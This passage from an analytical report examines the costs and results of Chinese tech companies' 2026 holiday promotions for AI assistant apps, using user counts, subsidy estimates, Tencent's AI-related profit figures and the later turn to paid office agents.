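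Multiplying each app's users by the average number of uses per user gives a better idea of its total activity. Doubao's users opened it about 30 billion times in September, or 63% of all uses of stand-alone AI apps in QuestMobile's data. DeepSeek had about 17%. The Qwen app had less than 7%, although it had 35 million more monthly users than DeepSeek.

People also seem to be spending as long in Doubao again as they did before the holiday. They used it for 132.5 minutes a month over 13 days, or about ten minutes per day of use, close to the 10.2 minutes that Morgan Stanley reported from before the campaign. The fall to 8.7 minutes in February was therefore probably temporary, assuming that QuestMobile measured time the same way both times.

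Between June and September, Doubao's uses per person fell by 6.1% and time per person by 7.8%, while DeepSeek's rose by 5.8% and 9.5%. Doubao was still adding users, so its total uses stayed about the same or grew by around 3%, depending on whether QuestMobile's count of 382 million users was for May or June. As in February, the average may have fallen because new users opened the app less often, but existing users may also have lost interest.

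QuestMobile concluded in its November report that the "entrance war" (入口大战), the fight to become the AI gateway, was nearly over. It thought the companies were now competing to get people to use their assistants more often, rather than simply to sign up. The order of the three largest apps had stayed the same since the first half of the year.

But many people had not settled on a single assistant. Doubao, the Qwen app and DeepSeek had a combined 700 million monthly users in September, but only 546 million people used any stand-alone AI app, so at least 77 million must have used more than one of the three that month. The delivery driver who drank his free tea and went back to Doubao would count as lost to Alibaba, but someone who orders lunch through the Qwen app would not, even if they also ask Doubao for advice.

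## What did the campaigns cost, and did they pay?

The four companies probably spent around 8 billion yuan, or about $1.2 billion, on the holiday contest. By November 2026, none had shown that the people it attracted brought in enough money to cover the cost. Their AI revenue was growing fast by then, but the clearest examples came from office products they launched after the holiday.

### From 4.5 billion yuan to 8 billion

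Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu announced budgets totaling 4.5 billion yuan. Morgan Stanley estimated the total for all four companies at more than 8 billion yuan, according to a summary by Wallstreetcn.

| Company | Announced | Morgan Stanley's figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 3 billion yuan | More than 5 billion | 200 million orders at 25 yuan each, plus brand marketing |
| ByteDance | No total | More than 1.5 billion | Value of the prizes alone |
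| Tencent | 1 billion | 1 billion | Announced budget |
| Baidu | 500 million | 500 million | Announced budget |
| Total | 4.5 billion | More than 8 billion | |

Of the extra 3.5 billion yuan, 2 billion comes from the assumption that Alibaba overspent, and 1.5 billion is for ByteDance, which never announced a total.

The estimate for Alibaba is probably higher than what the vouchers cost, because it counts the full 25 yuan for every order. A customer who ordered an 18-yuan tea used only 18 yuan of a voucher. If the average discount was 15 yuan, 200 million orders would have cost the 3 billion yuan that Alibaba announced. The vouchers probably cost between 3 and 5 billion yuan, not including advertising.

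ByteDance's figure of 1.5 billion yuan is even less certain. It averages 15,000 yuan for each of the 100,000 prizes, which seems a lot for a drone or a 3D printer, though not for a humanoid robot. ByteDance may also have paid less than the retail price, since the manufacturers got publicity on national television. But the figure leaves out the cash draws and anything ByteDance paid for its place in the Spring Festival Gala, and Morgan Stanley thought the full cost was far higher.

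### How much did each added user cost?

Dividing these sums by the daily users each app had gained at its peak, according to QuestMobile, gives a rough price per user:

| App | Estimated spending | Daily users gained at the peak | Cost per added user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 1.5 billion yuan | 60.5 million | 25 yuan |
| Yuanbao | 1 billion yuan | 33.5 million | 30 yuan |
| Qwen app | 5 billion yuan | 56.5 million | 88 yuan |

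The table leaves out Baidu, because an unknown share of its money went to people in its search app.

Doubao's figure is the lowest, but it covers only the prizes. If the cash and the Gala partnership cost another 500 million yuan, the figure would rise to 33 yuan, higher than Yuanbao's.

The Qwen app's figure, 88 yuan per added user, depends most on the assumptions. It falls to 75 yuan if the baseline is the app's 7 million users on 5 February, which is more plausible than Morgan Stanley's 17 million, and to 45 if Alibaba also kept to its budget of 3 billion yuan. The app peaked on 7 February, the second day of a campaign that lasted more than three weeks. By that evening people had placed roughly 36 million orders, which cost Alibaba at most 900 million yuan in vouchers, or about 16 yuan per added user even with Morgan Stanley's baseline. Most of the money went on later orders, so the 88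 yuan partly measures what Alibaba paid to keep people coming back.

A person who opened an app once, on its busiest day, is also worth much less than one who still uses it in the autumn. The Qwen app had about 22 million more daily users on 30 September than before the vouchers. At a cost of 5 billion yuan, that is about 227 yuan per added user, or more for each user the vouchers brought in if some came because of later advertising or new features.

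The calculation hardly works for Yuanbao, because almost none of its gain in daily users lasted. *3大巨头、19款应用，争抢AI时代的第一张船票* (Li Mengran, 2026) cites a QuestMobile count of 37.3 million monthly users in September 2026. This is only about 4 million more than the figure Caixin gave for a year earlier, although the two counts may not use the same method.

### What did Alibaba get for a voucher?

Alibaba's vouchers produced sales as well as visits to the app. A June column on TMTPost contrasted them with Yuanbao's red packets, which it described as more like a one-off game.

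Even so, a subsidized sale can lose a lot of money. Suppose Alibaba earned a 10% commission on a 28-yuan tea. It would get back 2.80 yuan of the 25 it had given away, and would need about eight more orders at full price to recover the rest, not counting delivery or computing costs. If the customer would have bought the same tea through Taobao anyway, the first order brought in nothing extra. An order that would otherwise have gone to Meituan was worth more, because it took business from a competitor.

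Whether the vouchers paid off therefore depends on how many full-price orders followed, a figure that has not been published. According to the column, Alibaba's delivery and payment services gave it an advantage that startups could not quickly copy, but the 3 billion yuan in subsidies had so far contributed far more to the app's growth than those services had.

### Why more users can mean higher losses

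Internet companies have often spent heavily to win users and made the money back from advertising. Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI* argued that this plan works poorly for AI assistants. An ordinary app can serve one more person for almost nothing, but an assistant has to run a large model for every answer, so its costs rise as it gains users. It also lacks the network effect that helped WeChat.

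TMTPost's November column *元宝退？WorkBuddy进* said the cost can also rise as each person uses the assistant more. Sending a WeChat message does not require a new run of an AI model, but asking Yuanbao to research a question does.

Serving a user can soon cost more than attracting one. If answering a typical user's questions costs 2 yuan a month, a year of answers costs 24 yuan, about as much as ByteDance gave away in prizes for each added user. A campaign that keeps its users would then cost more than one that loses them, unless the users bring in revenue.

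Computing use was rising. TMTPost reported that Doubao's models processed more than 120 trillion tokens a day by March, up from 63 trillion in late December. In *China's AI app market*, a note for the consultancy Sinolytics, Zhu (2026) expected computing costs to push the leading apps towards charging. But the token totals probably include use by businesses that pay for ByteDance's models, so part of the growth also brought in money.

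The objection is weaker for the cost of developing a model. A company pays that cost once, so the cost per user falls as more people use the model. A service with high running costs can also make money if each use brings in more than it costs, but most uses of the assistants brought in nothing.

### What do Tencent's accounts show?

Tencent's new AI products reduced its adjusted operating profit by 8.8 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, which included the giveaway, according to the company's figures for that profit with and without them. Adjusted operating profit leaves out some non-cash items and effects of acquisitions. The products were Yuanbao, the Hy family of models, the programming and office assistants CodeBuddy and WorkBuddy, and an agent called QClaw.

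The table combines Tencent's first-quarter presentation (Tencent, 2026) with its third-quarter announcement. The second-quarter difference comes from Huxiu's *小微日活3000万* (2026), and that quarter's profit without AI products is calculated from it.

| Quarter | Adjusted operating profit | Without new AI products | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 69.3 billion yuan | 71.9 billion | 2.6 billion |
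| October–December 2025 | 69.5 billion | 76.5 billion | 7.0 billion |
| January–March 2026 | 75.6 billion | 84.4 billion | 8.8 billion |
| April–June 2026 | 75.6 billion | 86.1 billion | 10.5 billion |
| July–September 2026 | 68.1 billion | 83.3 billion | 15.2 billion |

The holiday can explain only a small part of this. Even if Tencent paid out the whole billion yuan, the giveaway would account for about 11% of the first-quarter difference. The new products had already reduced profit by 7 billion yuan in the previous quarter, before the giveaway began. Tencent's first-quarter spending on sales and marketing was 44% higher than a year earlier, but 13% lower than in the last quarter of 2025.

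The difference kept growing after the giveaway ended. Tencent's adjusted operating profit fell 6% from a year earlier in the third quarter, but would have risen 8% without the new AI products. Yet Tencent had cut its spending on Yuanbao by November, and its third-quarter sales and marketing costs were only 6% higher than a year earlier. Huxiu reported that research and development spending rose 42%, to 32.4 billion yuan.

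Huxiu also found that the new products reduced Tencent's gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of providing its services) by only about 2 billion yuan. Tencent therefore spent most of the 15.2 billion on developing models and products. Serving users cost more than 2 billion, because the products' revenue offset part of that cost. Even so, the quarter's results give little support to the idea that Tencent's losses came mainly from answering questions on Yuanbao. The objection may apply more strongly to Doubao, which has about 11 times as many monthly users.

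The November column on TMTPost warned against treating the 15.2 billion as Yuanbao's own loss, or as everything Tencent spent on AI. By the third quarter Tencent had dropped QClaw from its list and added Xiaowei, an assistant inside WeChat, so the first and last rows of 2026 don't cover quite the same products. The difference also leaves out most of the cost of new equipment, which companies charge against profit over several years. Tencent's capital spending reached 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, more than six times the figure a year earlier and far more than the billion yuan in red packets.

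There is much less evidence for ByteDance. TMTPost mentioned reports that the company's net profit fell by more than 70% in 2025, partly because of heavy spending on AI computing. Even if the reports are right, the fall came before the 2026 holiday and can't be a result of it.

### Could assistants pay for themselves?

Running a model is getting cheaper. In November, Tencent released Hy4 flash, a smaller model that cost one-twentieth as much per task as the full Hy4 on Tencent's internal test, according to IT168's *腾讯Q3财报* (2026). Eastmoney's *WorkBuddy为何能跑出十倍增长曲线？* (2026) reported that Martin Lau, Tencent's president, expected equipment prices to stay high through 2027 and fall noticeably in 2028.

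Lower costs helped Tencent plan a wider release of Xiaowei. Lau said that even if all 1.4 billion WeChat users had it, Xiaowei would cost less per quarter than Yuanbao had early in the year. Xiaowei runs on a fairly small model, and Lau acknowledged that Tencent had deliberately made it less powerful than Muse, Meta's personal agent. Yuanbao's costs early in the year may include the red packets, which would make Xiaowei look cheaper by comparison. Still, the comparison suggests that Tencent can reach far more people by putting a simple assistant in an app they already use.

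Cheaper answers may not lower the total bill, though. If the cost of a task falls by 95% but people give the assistant 20 times as many tasks, the company spends as much as before. Users may also come to expect the larger, more expensive model.

Another option is to charge users. On 4 May Doubao listed three subscriptions in Apple's App Store, at 68, 200 and 500 yuan a month. TMTPost reported a poll of more than 90,000 people in which 43% said they would stop using Doubao if it charged. It also cited an unnamed data firm's estimate that the app lost about 6.1 million users in a month. QuestMobile's figures show no lasting damage, with Doubao's monthly audience at 368 million in May, about 23 million more than in March. The basic service remained free, so some people who said they would leave may have stayed.

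Subscriptions could cover a campaign like ByteDance's even if only a small share of users paid. If 1% of Doubao's May users paid 68 yuan a month, ByteDance would collect about 250 million yuan a month and cover the estimated value of the Gala prizes in six months. But ByteDance does not appear to have published its subscriber numbers, and subscribers may be heavy users who cost a lot to serve. TMTPost saw the wide range of prices as a test of who was willing to pay, and expected shopping on Douyin to bring a larger return than subscriptions, mostly after 2027.

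An assistant that sells things can earn a commission instead, as Alibaba was already doing with the Qwen app. Lau suggested that Tencent could charge merchants when its users' AI agents dealt with the merchants' agents. If Xiaowei ordered a coffee through a shop's mini-program, a small app that runs inside WeChat, Tencent might take a fee for bringing in the customer. Lau said that adding 10% or 20% to WeChat's revenue, which he put at several hundred billion yuan a year, would be considerable, and that Tencent should know within six to 12 months whether AI could do it. If WeChat's revenue were 300 billion yuan, a 10% increase would be 30 billion a year, about twice the amount by which the new AI products reduced profit in the third quarter alone. But Lau was describing a possibility, and Tencent had not reported any revenue from Xiaowei.

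Advertising is the most familiar way for a free app to make money. Tencent's advertising revenue rose by 19% in the third quarter, which the company attributed partly to AI that chooses which advertisements to show. Those advertisements appeared in Tencent's established services, not in Yuanbao's answers, so the gain was a return on AI in general and not on Yuanbao itself. The gross margin on advertising fell from 57% to 52%, partly because of the cost of running AI. People might also trust an assistant's suggestions less if companies had paid for them.

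### The turn to office work

The companies looked for customers who were more willing to pay. In July ByteDance decided to merge the product team of Lark, its workplace messaging app, into Doubao's team. ByteDance was making about $4 billion a year from AI, the most any Chinese company had publicly claimed, according to *ByteDance tops China’s AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao* (Stanciuc, 2026). Levi Li (2026), in *ByteDance merges Lark with Doubao after AI revenue hits US$4B run rate*, described the sum as an annualized rate for the company's large-model business. It therefore covers much more than the Doubao app, and no published breakdown connects any of it to the holiday's new users.

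On 25 August ByteDance launched Doubao Work, an AI agent for office tasks. It can divide a job into steps, use other software to carry them out and, with the user's permission, operate a computer. By 18 November it had more than 8 million daily users and more than 2 billion yuan in annual recurring revenue from business customers, according to Lü (2026), in *豆包工作日活突破800万，企业客户ARR突破20亿元*. Annual recurring revenue is what current customers would pay over a year at their current rate. Doubao Work was less than three months old, so at that rate ByteDance can't yet have collected 2 billion yuan.

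ByteDance announced these numbers three minutes before Tencent's results call, according to Huxiu's *腾讯不能只有WorkBuddy* (2026). On the call, Tencent said WorkBuddy had more than 10 million daily users and was earning at a rate of more than $500 million (about 3.4 billion yuan) a year.

The two revenue figures are hard to compare. Tencent extrapolated its figure from one week of sales, just after it had released a new model and around the time a free offer ended. The figure is also gross revenue, and Tencent has to use some of it to pay other companies for the many models of theirs that WorkBuddy runs. ByteDance counted only business customers and did not publish its method.

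Alibaba combined three workplace products, QoderWork, Wukong and MuleRun, into Qwen Office. Baidu has a competing agent called Baidu Dazi (百度搭子).

All of these products face doubts about whether Chinese companies will pay for software. Zhang Fa'en, chief scientist at the AI company AInnovation, told Yicai that companies had not fully developed the habit and that an office agent must cut costs or save time to be worth buying. Lau had been cautious about the market for similar reasons but had changed his mind. He said that customers can't easily pirate a service that runs on Tencent's computers, and that Tencent can charge for the tokens they use rather than a fixed fee. Some users were spending as much as 40,000 yuan a month. They are probably exceptional, but an office worker who spends even 100 yuan a month is worth far more to Tencent than someone who opens Yuanbao to collect a few cents.

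### Did consumer reach help to sell office products?

The rankings for September offer little sign of it. QuestMobile put Doubao first among stand-alone AI apps, but Doubao Work was only fifth among office agents. Tencent had the reverse result:

| Company | Consumer app, monthly users | Office agent, monthly users | Office agent's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Doubao, 419 million | Doubao Work, fewer than 7.9 million | 5 |
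| Alibaba | Qwen app, 158 million | Qwen Office, 7.9 million | 3 |
| Tencent | Yuanbao, 37.3 million | WorkBuddy, 32.4 million | 1 |
| Baidu | | Baidu Dazi, 9.8 million | 2 |

The comparison is a little unfair to ByteDance because Doubao Work had been available for only about five weeks by the end of September, while Tencent had launched WorkBuddy in March. ByteDance's later figure of 8 million daily users is higher than QuestMobile's count for the whole of September, so either Doubao Work grew very quickly in the autumn or ByteDance counted its users differently.

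There is no good evidence that Doubao's consumer audience produced Doubao Work's sales, let alone that the people who joined on New Year's Eve did. ByteDance has not published how many of Doubao Work's users came from the main app, or whether any business bought it because its staff already used Doubao. The Doubao name could well have contributed to such fast growth, since someone who already asks Doubao for advice at home may be more willing to try it at work, and ByteDance can advertise to hundreds of millions of people at little cost.

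Access to workplaces seems a more likely explanation for Tencent's lead. Li Mengran noted that people could use WorkBuddy within WeChat and WeCom, Tencent's messaging app for businesses, where many already talked to colleagues. Ding Boran, an investor she interviewed, thought Alibaba and ByteDance had a similar advantage through their own workplace apps, DingTalk and Lark. All three companies had these apps before the holiday and did not need red packets to build them. Baidu has no workplace app of similar size, yet its agent came second, so such an app can't be essential for winning early users. It may matter more when a company chooses which agent to pay for and connect to its internal systems.
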